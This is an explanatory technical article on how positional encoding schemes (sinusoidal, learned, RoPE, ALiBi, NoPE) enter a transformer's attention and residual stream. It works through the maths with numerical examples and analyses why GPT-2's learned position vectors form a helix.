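# How positional encoding schemes enter a transformer's linear algebra

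## Where can position enter a transformer's computation?

A transformer is a neural network that maps a sequence of items to a sequence of vectors, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Earlier recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time, so word order automatically shaped the computation. The transformer processes all words in parallel, which makes training much faster but loses the order information that sequential reading provided. Positional encoding is the general name for any method of restoring this information.

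### One layer of the network

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table assigns each token $t$ a vector $e(t)$ of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, $d$ is 768. Each position $i$ in the text has a vector $x_i$, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Each later component adds its output to $x_i$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The components pass information to one another through the stream, but no processing happens in the stream itself.

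A layer consists of attention, which carries information between positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Attention runs several heads side by side. Each head has its own learned matrices and computes a query, a key and a value from every stream vector:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The attention score $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j$ measures how well the key at position $j$ matches the query at position $i$. The softmax function then turns the scores of one query into positive attention weights that sum to 1:

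$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because a dot product of two random vectors has a variance that grows with their length, and very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to $d$ numbers. With $h$ running over the heads, the whole layer is

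$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_j a^h_{ij} v^h_j, \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 \tilde{x}_i + b_1) + b_2$$

The second equation is the MLP, which consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. One such function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, though many models use a smoother function. The MLP uses the same weights at every position, so its output can depend on a token's place in the text only if $\tilde{x}_i$ already contains information about that place.

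Models that generate text apply a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Implementations set every score with $j > i$ to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero. Without the mask, a model in training could look up the next token instead of predicting it. BERT, a Google model for analysing text rather than generating it, has no causal mask.

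LayerNorm keeps the vectors at a manageable size. It computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + b$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, $g$ and $b$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Vaswani and colleagues apply it after each addition to the stream; Elhage and colleagues apply it each time a component reads from the stream. In the second arrangement everything except the division by $\sigma$ is a fixed linear map plus a constant, and one can multiply it into the neighbouring weights. The formula $q_i = W_Q x_i$ therefore survives LayerNorm up to a constant and a scale factor that differs from token to token.

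### Where a head attends and what it copies

Substituting the definitions into one another gives a more useful form of a head:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j, \qquad \text{output at } i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from those tokens. With $d = 768$ and $d_h = 64$, both are 768 by 768 matrices of rank at most 64, so a single head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream.

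Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two matrices separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running a model that has only attention layers, storing all its attention weights, and then running it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens, and the query-key matrices no longer affect it.

The same experiment distinguishes two kinds of positional scheme. If a scheme changes only the scores, it directly affects only the stored weights, which are scalars. The head still writes a weighted average of the vectors $W_O W_V x_j$, and the scheme adds no position term to them. If a scheme instead adds a position vector $p_j$ to $x_j$, the head also writes $a_{ij} W_O W_V p_j$, and the next layer receives the result along with the rest of the residual stream.

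### Why order has to be supplied

Take the tokens *dog*, *bites* and *man*, in a model with no mask and no positional encoding. A first-layer score then depends on two token embeddings and on nothing else. Suppose that for the query *bites* the exponentiated scores are 3 for *dog*, 1 for *bites* and 1 for *man*. The weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the head averages the values to

$$0.6\,v_{dog} + 0.2\,v_{bites} + 0.2\,v_{man}$$

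Reversing the sentence to *man bites dog* only reorders the three terms in the sum, so *bites* receives exactly the same vector. *Dog* and *man* also receive the same vectors as before. The outputs for the two sentences are therefore the same three vectors in a different order, and nothing in them shows whether the dog bites or is bitten.

The argument holds for sequences of any length. Let a permutation $\pi$ move the token at position $i$ to position $\pi(i)$. Each score moves with its pair of tokens, so $s'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} = s_{ij}$. Every softmax denominator sums the same terms, and LayerNorm and the MLP apply the same function at every position. The layer therefore returns its old outputs in permuted order, and the same argument applies to the next layer. *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) gives the matrix version of this proof and calls the property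 order invariance. The exact term is permutation equivariance, because the outputs move with the inputs.

*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the induction through all layers and presents the result as a theorem that positional encoding is necessary. This claim is too strong for language models that generate text, such as GPT-2, because the induction needs a softmax over every token in the sequence, as in BERT.

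With the causal mask back in the example, the token *bites* in *dog bites man* can attend only to *dog* and itself, with weights 0.75 and 0.25. In *man bites dog*, it can attend only to *man* and itself, with weights 0.5 and 0.5. The two outputs now differ, even without positional encoding. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Transformer Dissection* that masked attention is not permutation-equivariant. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) connects this to the later finding that causal transformers can train successfully without positional encoding. However, Li (2026) points out in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that the mask supplies a direction but no fine measure of distance.

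### The points of entry

Tsai and colleagues divide attention into the input features, the function that compares a query with a key, the values, and the set of keys that a query can attend to. Position can enter at each of these. It helps to split the comparison further, into the query and key vectors and the score they produce, because current models encode position at both points.

The oldest method adds a position vector to each token embedding once, before the first layer, so all later computation starts from the sum. The vectors can be learned absolute embeddings, with one trained vector per position, or a fixed sinusoidal encoding, with sines and cosines at several frequencies. Vaswani and colleagues tried both and found nearly identical translation quality. They kept the sinusoids because they hoped these would work on sentences longer than any in training, which contain positions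 that a learned table has no vectors for.

A scheme can instead change the queries and keys inside each head without changing the residual stream. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on position only through the offset between the two tokens. RoPE does not rotate the values, as the layer equations in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) show. The Shortformer, an earlier language model from 2021, adds sinusoidal vectors to the input of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ but not to that of $W_V$. Dufter and colleagues note that every layer has to add these vectors again because the heads' outputs no longer carry them forward. Elhage and colleagues used a similar mechanism in their small models.

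The attention score is a single number for each pair of tokens, and a positional scheme can add another number to it. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens, with a different slope for each head. Google's T5 learns the numbers it adds, one for each head and each range of distances.

Position can also go into the values. In a 2018 scheme by Shaw and colleagues, a head copies $v_j$ plus a learned vector for the distance between the two tokens, so its output carries distance information directly. Tsai and colleagues classify this scheme as having position-free values, which is true only of the version without the added vector. In their own tests on German-English translation and Wikipedia text prediction, models did consistently better without position in the values. These benchmarks are modest by present standards, but later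 designs have mostly left position out of the values too, and none of the five schemes below adds position specifically there.

| Scheme | Point of entry | Formula | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute embeddings | input vector | $x_i = e(t_i) + p_i$, with $p_i$ trained | GPT-2 |
| Sinusoidal encoding | input vector | $x_i = e(t_i) + p_i$, with $p_{i,2r} = \sin(i/10000^{2r/d})$ and $p_{i,2r+1} = \cos(i/10000^{2r/d})$ | the original Transformer |
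| RoPE | queries and keys | $s_{ij} = (R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j)$, with $R_i$ a rotation | Llama |
| ALiBi | score | $s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_h} - m_h (i-j)$ for $j \le i$, with $m_h$ the slope of head $h$ | BLOOM |
| NoPE (no positional encoding) | causal mask only | $a_{ij} = 0$ for $j > i$ | Kimi K3, in part |

The model column follows Li's survey, which acknowledges help from OpenAI's Codex and is best used as a guide to the technical reports behind it. The entry for Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs qualifying because the model is not a pure case of NoPE. Its ordinary attention layers inject no position into their queries and keys, but other layers process the text recurrently and so supply order.

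Real models can also fit more than one row of the table. GPT-2, BLOOM and Llama all have a causal mask, which gives each a second source of order besides its explicit positional encoding. Some recent designs also use two schemes within a single head. According to Li, GLM-5 rotates 64 coordinates of its queries and keys and leaves another 192 unrotated. RoPE is nonetheless the usual choice, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls it the predominant method.

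### Injection, presence and use

The table shows only where each scheme injects position, which is a property of the architecture and can be read from the code. Whether the residual stream ends up containing position depends on the trained model. To find out, one has to run texts through the network and check whether the vectors at different positions differ systematically. Even if they do, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

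The residual stream can carry positional information even when the position mechanism injects none, because the mask gives every token a different left context and the heads write the results into the stream. Elhage and colleagues correctly remark that their own position mechanism, like the rotary one, "doesn't put positional information into the residual stream", but this applies only to direct injection.

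Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for traces of absolute position in three families of models with RoPE. They first predicted each head's scores from the offset $i-j$ alone, with a free parameter for every offset. Then they added $i$ and $j$ as predictors and measured how much more of the variance the fit explained. If RoPE were the only source of position, the gain should be close to zero. For the most affected head in each model, the gain was about 5% of the variance in Llama-3.2-1B, 11% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 24% in Mistral-7B. The average over Llama's heads was only about 1%, and most of the effect was within the first 25 tokens. Llama's average was about the same on random tokens as on natural text, so the effect does not come from patterns in the text, such as the way articles tend to open. Ruscio and colleagues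 attribute it partly to the causal mask and partly to position-dependent content in the residual stream.

*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) raises the possibility that position information added at the input gets lost in the upper layers. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever enters it persists until some component actively cancels it. Neither point is a measurement, and the answer may well differ between models.

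Finding position information in the stream does not show that the model uses it either. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) computes from the weights alone how strongly the directions that one component writes to overlap with those that another reads from. The writers include GPT-2's table of position vectors. A strong overlap means that a head could read position, but Wang describes the map as showing which channels are permitted, not which ones the model uses on actual text. To test what a group of heads contributed, Wang had to disable them, and the model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy repeated sequences from its context. The equivalent test for position is to delete the position-dependent part of the stream and see whether the attention weights or the predictions change.

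## What happens when a position vector is added to the token embedding?

Learned absolute embeddings and the sinusoidal encoding both start the residual stream at

$$x_i = e_i + p_i$$

where $e_i$ is short for $e(t_i)$, the embedding of the token at position $i$. Every head and every MLP reads this sum and never the two parts separately. Whether a component can still respond to one part alone depends on its weights and on the directions in which the two kinds of vector point.

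### Four terms in the first-layer score

Write $W_{QK}$ for the query-key matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ and leave LayerNorm aside for now. Multiplying out the score of a first-layer head gives

$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$$

The token-token term $e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j$ is the score the head would compute with no positional encoding, and it lets *bites* attend to *dog* wherever the two words are. The token-position term $e_i^\top W_{QK} p_j$ lets a query token attend more to certain positions, so that every full stop could attend to the first token of the text. The position-token term $p_i^\top W_{QK} e_j$ lets the query's position affect which key tokens it attends to. The position-position term $p_i^\top W_{QK} p_j$ depends only on the two positions. A head that used only this term would have the same attention pattern on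 every text of a given length, such as always attending to the previous token.

Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, object to the two mixed terms. They argue that a word has little to do with its absolute position in a text, especially in BERT, whose training inputs join passages in a way that lets almost any word appear anywhere. They plotted the four terms for a batch of sentences in a trained BERT, and both mixed terms looked uniform. A uniform term has no effect on attention, because the softmax cancels any constant added to all of a query's scores. The plot is fairly weak evidence, though, because it covers only one batch, and any averaging over sentences would hide a preference that only a few tokens have.

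Ke and colleagues also object that words and positions go through the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$, although they carry very different information. Sharing these matrices is less restrictive than it seems. If the token embeddings and the position vectors occupy linearly independent subspaces, $W_{QK}$ can act on each of the four pairings as if it had a separate block for each. The only constraint is that the blocks share the rank of $W_{QK}$, which is at most 64 in a head with queries of length 64. Ke and colleagues instead propose dropping the mixed terms and giving positions their own matrices.

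### The sinusoidal vectors

The formula of Vaswani and colleagues fills the $d$ coordinates of a position vector in pairs. Pair $r$, with $r$ running from 0 to $d/2 - 1$, has the frequency $\omega_r = 10000^{-2r/d}$ and holds

$$p_t^{(r)} = \begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega_r t \\ \cos \omega_r t \end{pmatrix}$$

Each pair is a point that moves around a circle by $\omega_r$ radians per token. Li compares the pairs to clocks, where the fast ones distinguish neighbouring positions and the slow ones distinguish distant parts of the text. The original model has $d = 512$ and therefore 256 pairs. The fastest pair repeats every $2\pi$ (about 6.3) tokens, and the slowest repeats about every 60,600 tokens.

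All position vectors have the same length. Each sine-cosine pair contributes $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$ to the squared length, so the squared length is $d/2$, and the length is 16 for $d = 512$. Vaswani and colleagues multiply the token embeddings by $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ before adding the position vectors. A token embedding of length 1 would then have length 22.6, on the same scale as the position vector.

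The pairs also have a useful shift property, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives from the angle-addition formulas:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos k\omega_r & \sin k\omega_r \\ -\sin k\omega_r & \cos k\omega_r \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega_r t \\ \cos \omega_r t \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sin \omega_r (t+k) \\ \cos \omega_r (t+k) \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is a rotation that does not depend on $t$. Placing one such block per frequency along the diagonal gives a matrix $S_k$ with $p_{t+k} = S_k\, p_t$ for every $t$. For example, $S_2$ maps $p_3$ to $p_5$ and $p_{300}$ to $p_{302}$. The encoding needs both sine and cosine because the sine at position $t+k$ depends on the cosine at position $t$.

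The identity for the cosine of a difference gives the dot product of two position vectors:

$$p_i^\top p_j = \sum_r \cos\big((i-j)\,\omega_r\big)$$

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2019) prove in *TENER*, which presents a transformer for finding names in text, that the dot product of two sinusoidal position vectors depends only on the offset between them. They also point out that the cosine is symmetric, so a key three tokens ahead gives the same value as a key three tokens behind. Their plot shows that the value tends to fall with distance, but not steadily.

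Two frequencies are enough to see all of this in numbers. Take $\omega = 1$ and $\omega = 0.1$, the two fastest in an encoding with $d = 8$. Positions 3 and 5 then have the vectors

$$p_3 = (0.141,\ -0.990,\ 0.296,\ 0.955), \qquad p_5 = (-0.959,\ 0.284,\ 0.479,\ 0.878)$$

Both have squared length 2. The matrix that moves any position two tokens forward is

$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.416 & 0.909 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.909 & -0.416 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.980 & 0.199 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.199 & 0.980 \end{pmatrix}$$

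Its first row times $p_3$ gives $-0.416 \times 0.141 + 0.909 \times (-0.990) = -0.959$, the first entry of $p_5$. The dot products are as follows.

| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pair | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Slow pair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 1.54 | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 1.16 | 1.79 |

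At offset 6, the fast pair has almost completed a turn, so it is nearly back to its value at offset 0. The slow pair accounts for most of the remaining difference.

### A head that attends two tokens back

The shift matrix makes it easy to write down a head that always attends $k$ tokens back. Let $W_Q$ be the identity and $W_K = \eta S_k$, where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets how sharp the attention is. The position-position term becomes

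$$p_i^\top (\eta S_k)\, p_j = \eta\, p_i^\top p_{j+k}$$

All position vectors have the same length, so this product is largest when $p_{j+k}$ equals $p_i$, which happens at $j = i - k$.

With the two frequencies above, $k = 2$ and $\eta = 10$, the keys at positions 0 to 5 have scores of −0.3, 5.6, 15.4, 20, 15.4 and 5.6 for a query at position 5. After the softmax, position 3 gets 98% of the weight (ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, which a larger $\eta$ can offset). With $\eta = 1$, it gets only 35%. In a longer text, the near-repetition at offset 6 also receives noticeable weight. For a query at position 20, the key at position 12 gets about 12% as much weight as the intended key at position 18. Adding more frequencies removes such near-repetitions.

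*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) builds on this head in a proof that a two-layer transformer can search a graph. Its heads attend $\ell$ tokens back if the current token is a chosen trigger, and to the first token otherwise. The query matrix has an upper part that outputs $p_i$ and a lower part that outputs $p_1$ times a number $c_i$, which is 0 for the trigger token and at least 1 for every other. The key matrix outputs $\eta p_{j+\ell}$ above and $\eta p_j$ below. The score is then

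$$s_{ij} = \eta\left(p_i^\top p_{j+\ell} + \xi\, c_i\, p_1^\top p_j\right)$$

where $\xi$ is a large constant and the paper counts positions from 1. For the trigger token $c_i$ is zero, which leaves only the look-back. For any other token the part with $\xi$ outweighs the look-back and sends the attention to position 1. That part is a token-position term, because the query's token decides which absolute position the head prefers. Ke and colleagues may be right that BERT makes little use of such terms, but a head that should act only at certain tokens has a clear use for them. In the graph task, these heads act at the marker that ends each edge and copy the two nodes the edge connects.

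### When the score depends only on distance

Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids because they expected the shift property to make relative attention easy to learn. The sinusoids alone don't make any head attend by distance. The dot product $p_i^\top p_j$ depends only on the offset, but a head computes $p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_j$, and $W_{QK}$ can be any matrix of low enough rank.

Suppose a text moves $c$ positions to the right, perhaps because someone puts a title in front of it. Each $p_i$ becomes $S_c\, p_i$, and the position-position term becomes $p_i^\top S_c^\top W_{QK} S_c\, p_j$. For this to equal the old term at every shift, $W_{QK}$ has to commute with the rotations. Horn, Shridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Translational Equivariance in Kernelizable Attention*, show that for a single frequency it is enough if the matrix has the form

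$$\begin{pmatrix} \alpha & \beta \\ -\beta & \alpha \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{which gives the score} \quad \alpha \cos\big((i-j)\omega\big) + \beta \sin\big((i-j)\omega\big)$$

The sine changes sign when $i$ and $j$ are swapped, so a head with $\beta \neq 0$ can distinguish left from right, which the plain dot product cannot do. A general 2 by 2 matrix has four free entries, two more than this form allows. The extra two degrees of freedom contribute the sine and cosine of $(i+j)\omega$, which change when the whole text shifts position.

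With $d = 512$, the full matrix has 262,144 entries, but the matrices whose scores depend only on distance form a family with 512 free parameters, two per frequency. Each block has rank 2, so a head with 64-dimensional queries can use at most 32 of the 256 frequencies this way. A random matrix almost never belongs to this family. When Yan and colleagues put two random matrices between the position vectors, the distance pattern disappeared from both plots. Dufter and colleagues conclude that the two projections in a real head destroy the properties of the dot product. That is right for arbitrary projections, such as those at the start of training, but the look-back head has two projections and still depends exactly on distance.

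*Momentum Attention* (2026) describes a variant in which the sinusoidal vectors are added directly to the queries and keys, and presents it as the classical scheme. The product of $p_i$ and $p_j$ then has no matrix between them, so every head's score includes the sum of cosines, whether or not it is useful. The paper observes that only the position-position term carries relative position, which is also true of the original scheme. For a given query token, a token-position term depends only on $j$. If that term varies with $j$, the head responds to absolute position, even if its position-position term depends only on the offset $j - i$.

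What a head learns therefore depends on the training data. Horn and colleagues trained small image classifiers on centred pictures of digits and clothes. One version added absolute position vectors to the input. Another restricted the position-position term to the distance-only form and removed position from the mixed terms and the values. On ordinary test images, both scored 98.8% on digits, and they scored 90.6% and 90.4% on clothes. When the researchers shifted the test images three pixels to the left, the unrestricted model's accuracy on trousers fell almost to zero, while the restricted model's was still about 80% at eight pixels. The models differ in more than the position-position term, so the experiment doesn't isolate that term's effect, but it shows that a model with added position vectors can rely heavily on absolute position when nothing in training discourages it.

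In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study data in which each block of tokens is placed at a random position, so absolute position predicts nothing. For attention-only models with sinusoidal vectors, they describe a small family of weight matrices whose positional members compare a position with itself or with positions one, two or more steps back. They prove that training that starts inside this family never leaves it, but they show only in experiments that ordinary training also moves towards it.

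Learned absolute embeddings have no built-in shift matrix. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a small language model on children's stories with 256 positions and $d = 512$. Nearby positions ended up with similar vectors, but the vectors changed much less smoothly across positions than sinusoids do. If the 256 vectors are linearly independent, some matrix maps each one to its predecessor, but in general that matrix needs a rank of about 255, and a head in that model is limited to rank 128 by its 128 dimensions. With a learned table, a lower-rank matrix can still look back one position approximately, but training has to find both the table and the matrix.

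### What a head copies

A head also copies the position vectors of the tokens it attends to. With $W_{OV}$ for the output-value matrix, its output is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, W_{OV}(e_j + p_j) = W_{OV} \sum_j a_{ij}\, e_j + W_{OV} \sum_j a_{ij}\, p_j$$

The last sum is the average position vector of the tokens the head attended to. Halvdansson's formula for additive encoding includes position in the queries and keys but not in the values, so it omits this sum. The sum contributes nothing to the head's output if $W_V$ maps all position vectors to zero, but that requires particular weights.

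How much positional detail survives depends on how widely the head spreads its attention. A head that attends only to token $j$ writes $W_{OV}\, p_j$. A head that attends evenly to the last ten tokens averages ten points on each circle. At $\omega = 1$, the points span more than a full turn and mostly cancel, so their average keeps 20% of the original length. At $\omega = 0.1$, they lie close together and the average keeps 96%. Broad attention therefore blurs exact positions but preserves the approximate region of the text.

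Over several layers the copies accumulate. Suppose a first-layer head with output-value matrix $B_1$ always attends to the previous token, and a second-layer head with matrix $B_2$ always attends three tokens back. Without LayerNorm and MLPs, the stream after the first head is

$$x_i' = e_i + p_i + B_1(e_{i-1} + p_{i-1})$$

The second head copies the whole of $x_{i-3}'$, including what the first head wrote there. The positional part of the stream is then

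$$p_i + B_1\, p_{i-1} + B_2\, p_{i-3} + B_2 B_1\, p_{i-4}$$

A later head can pick out $p_{i-4}$ only if the product $B_2 B_1$ maps it into directions that the other three position vectors don't occupy. With sinusoids, the copies in this example add no information, because $p_{i-1}$, $p_{i-3}$ and $p_{i-4}$ are all rotations of $p_i$. Copied positions do add information when a head chooses its token by content. For example, a head that attends to the last occurrence of a name writes that occurrence's position vector into the stream, and a later head can read from it where the name appeared.

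The four-term expansion is also complete only for the first layer. In the example, $x_i'$ has four parts, so a second-layer score has sixteen terms, some of which compare the query's own position with a position that the first head copied to the key. Musat and colleagues count $(H+1)^\ell$ routes by which an embedding can reach layer $\ell$ of an attention-only model with $H$ heads per layer, since it can skip each layer or pass through one of its heads. Eight heads per layer, as in the original Transformer, give 81 routes after two layers and 531,441 after six.

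### The MLP and LayerNorm

A head with fixed attention weights copies tokens and positions side by side, and the result is still a sum. The MLP can merge them. One of its hidden units computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top e_i + w^\top p_i + b)$$

Suppose $w^\top e_i$ is 1 for the token *The* and 0 for all others, $w^\top p_i$ is 1 at the start of the text and 0 elsewhere, and $b = -1$. The unit then outputs 1 for *The* at the start of a text and 0 otherwise. This output can't be written as a function of the token plus a function of the position. The MLP adds the result to the residual stream, where it is part of neither the token embedding nor the position vector.

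LayerNorm couples the two parts more subtly. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, reduce it to division by the length of the vector, because subtracting the mean doesn't affect the argument. If a projection $P$ extracts the positional part exactly, a head that reads the normalised stream gets

$$P\, \frac{x_i}{|x_i|} = \frac{p_i}{|e_i + p_i|}$$

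and the denominator contains the token. Orthogonality doesn't remove the dependence. It only turns the denominator into $\sqrt{|e_i|^2 + |p_i|^2}$, which still varies with the length of the token embedding.

Normalisation can make the look-back head from above attend to the wrong token. Suppose the token embeddings occupy extra coordinates, so that they are orthogonal to the position vectors, whose squared length is 2. The correct key, two tokens back, has a long embedding with $|e|^2 = 7$, and one of its neighbours has a short one with $|e|^2 = 2$, so the complete vectors have lengths 3 and 2. Before normalisation, the position products were 2.00 for the correct key and 1.54 for the neighbour. Dividing by the lengths gives 0.67 and 0.77, so the head now attends more to the neighbour, and a larger $\eta$ only increases the neighbour's weight relative to the correct key's. The query's length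 can't cause this error, because it scales all of that query's scores equally, which only makes the attention sharper or flatter.

Menary and colleagues prove that a head reading a normalised stream can depend on one part alone only if every part has constant length and the parts are orthogonal. Sinusoidal vectors have constant length by construction, but token embeddings can vary in length. In transformers that they trained to add numbers, about 90% of the lengths lay within 20% of the typical value. When they disturbed the lengths by up to 10%, sharp attention jumped to a different token in about 1% of cases. Interference therefore seems to be small in trained models of this kind, but the test used a single arithmetic task and simulated noise, so it gives only a rough idea of what happens in language models.

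In the original Transformer, this coupling begins only after the first attention heads, which take the unnormalised sum as input. In models that normalise the input to each sublayer, it also affects the first-layer scores, and each term of the four-term expansion is multiplied by $1/(|x_i||x_j|)$.

### Addition and concatenation

Many people have found it odd to add two vectors with such different meanings. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) calls it "akin to adding apples and oranges" and tries scaling the token embedding by 0.3, or passing it through a linear layer, before adding the position vector. The obvious alternative is to concatenate the two vectors, which keeps them separate.

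The two operations are closer than they look. A concatenated vector is the sum of two vectors padded with zeros:

$$\begin{pmatrix} e_i \\ p_i \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} e_i \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ p_i \end{pmatrix}$$

*Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (2023) reserves separate coordinates for position, which lets its proofs treat addition and concatenation as interchangeable. *Reasoning by Superposition* also reserves separate coordinates. Even without them, addition works as well as concatenation whenever the span of the token embeddings and the span of the position vectors share only the zero vector. One fixed matrix then recovers $p_i$ from $x_i$ exactly and another recovers $e_i$, so a head can read either. The two spans need to be orthogonal only when LayerNorm is applied before the head reads $x_i$, and in that case $e_i$ and $p_i$ must also each have constant length.

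The original Transformer doesn't meet even the weaker condition. Its 256 frequencies are all different, so the vectors of 512 consecutive positions span all 512 dimensions and leave none for the tokens. A linear map can therefore separate position and token only approximately. The slow frequencies make this easier because, over a text of 512 tokens, 82 of the 256 pairs turn by less than one radian. The position vectors therefore vary much less in some directions than in others, and the token embeddings can use the directions with little variation.

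*Transformers in Time-series Analysis* (2022) suggests that word and position vectors may lie in orthogonal subspaces, in which case the sum would lose nothing, but it supports this with an analogy to radio signals rather than a measurement. *Encoding Sentence Position in Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation with Concatenation* (2023) says that because the position vectors are fixed, training has to shape the token embeddings until the model can tell the two apart. The paper says this guarantees the distinction, but that claim is too strong because training only rewards a separation that lowers the error.

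Token and position vectors are easier to separate approximately in high dimension. Independent random vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.25 for $d = 16$ and 0.04 for $d = 512$. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) relies on this when it assumes orthonormal embeddings and notes that random Gaussian vectors come close. This also fits the rule of thumb in *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) that practitioners sum the vectors in high dimension and concatenate them in low dimension. But near-orthogonality between pairs of vectors is a weaker condition than separate subspaces. A head that reads position still picks up a small error from every token, and in a vocabulary of tens of thousands some errors will be well above the typical size. Only measurements on trained models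 such as GPT-2 can show how close their token embeddings are to orthogonal to the position directions.

Hallam and Tseng (2026), in *Fusion Matters*, compared the two operations directly in small text classifiers. Their concatenation includes a learned matrix that brings the result back to $d$ dimensions, which amounts to

$$W \begin{pmatrix} e_i \\ p_i \end{pmatrix} = W_1 e_i + W_2\, p_i$$

This still adds the two vectors, after applying one linear map to the tokens and another to the positions. With sinusoidal vectors, which are fixed, $W_2$ lets the model shrink the position vectors or turn them away from the tokens, which it could not otherwise do. The maps made no clear difference to accuracy on short news items (91.2% with plain addition, 90.9% with the maps) and film reviews (83.3% and 83.8%). On long scientific papers, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 63.4%. A learned gate that weighted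 token against position separately for each token reached 65.7%.

If the model learns its position vectors as well as its token embeddings, $W_1$ and $W_2$ don't let it represent anything new, because training could store $W_1 e$ and $W_2 p$ in the tables directly. Any difference in results would have to come from the training process or from chance. Hallam and Tseng found no advantage for concatenation with learned vectors. On the long papers, addition reached 62.3% and concatenation 60.8%, with standard deviations of about three points over five runs. The gain with sinusoidal vectors is less certain than the main results suggest, because the supplement reports the same averages with spreads of 1.1 and 2.3 points, while the main results give 0.3 points for both methods.

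## Why do GPT-2's learned position vectors form a helix?

GPT-2 small has a table of 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each position in its longest possible input, and each vector has 768 entries. The architecture imposes no relation between one row and the next. The rows start random, and training changes each row only through the prediction errors that depend on it. Neighbouring rows nevertheless end up close together, and most of the table follows one smooth curve.

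### The curve and its exceptions

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found the curve with principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average row and then finds the perpendicular directions along which the rows vary most. In GPT-2 small, three directions account for about 90% of the variance. In these three coordinates, the positions loop around an axis while drifting along it, forming a helix. The helix also explains the earlier observations that single coordinates of the table look like sine waves and that the cosine similarity between two rows rises and falls with the distance between them.

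Yedidia leaves position 0 out of the plots because it is always an outlier. This may be because it usually holds an end-of-text marker. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific explanation, based on the exceptionally high variance of the entries of $p_0$. The score for attending to position 0 is negative before normalisation, and LayerNorm divides it by this large spread, which raises it towards zero. Heads can then use the first token as an attention sink, a token that absorbs attention a head doesn't need to place elsewhere.

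Position 1023, the last one, is an outlier for a different reason. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that training never scored GPT-2's prediction of a 1,025th token, because the model accepts only 1,024. The causal mask lets $p_{1023}$ affect only that prediction, so its gradient would be zero. The vector would then stay near its small random starting values, which fits its unusually low variance.

In OpenAI's models, the first 100 or so positions also depart from the helix. Yedidia found that dropping them removes this irregularity and raises the share of variance that three directions explain. A separate PCA of the first 100 rows shows that early positions are further apart in these models.

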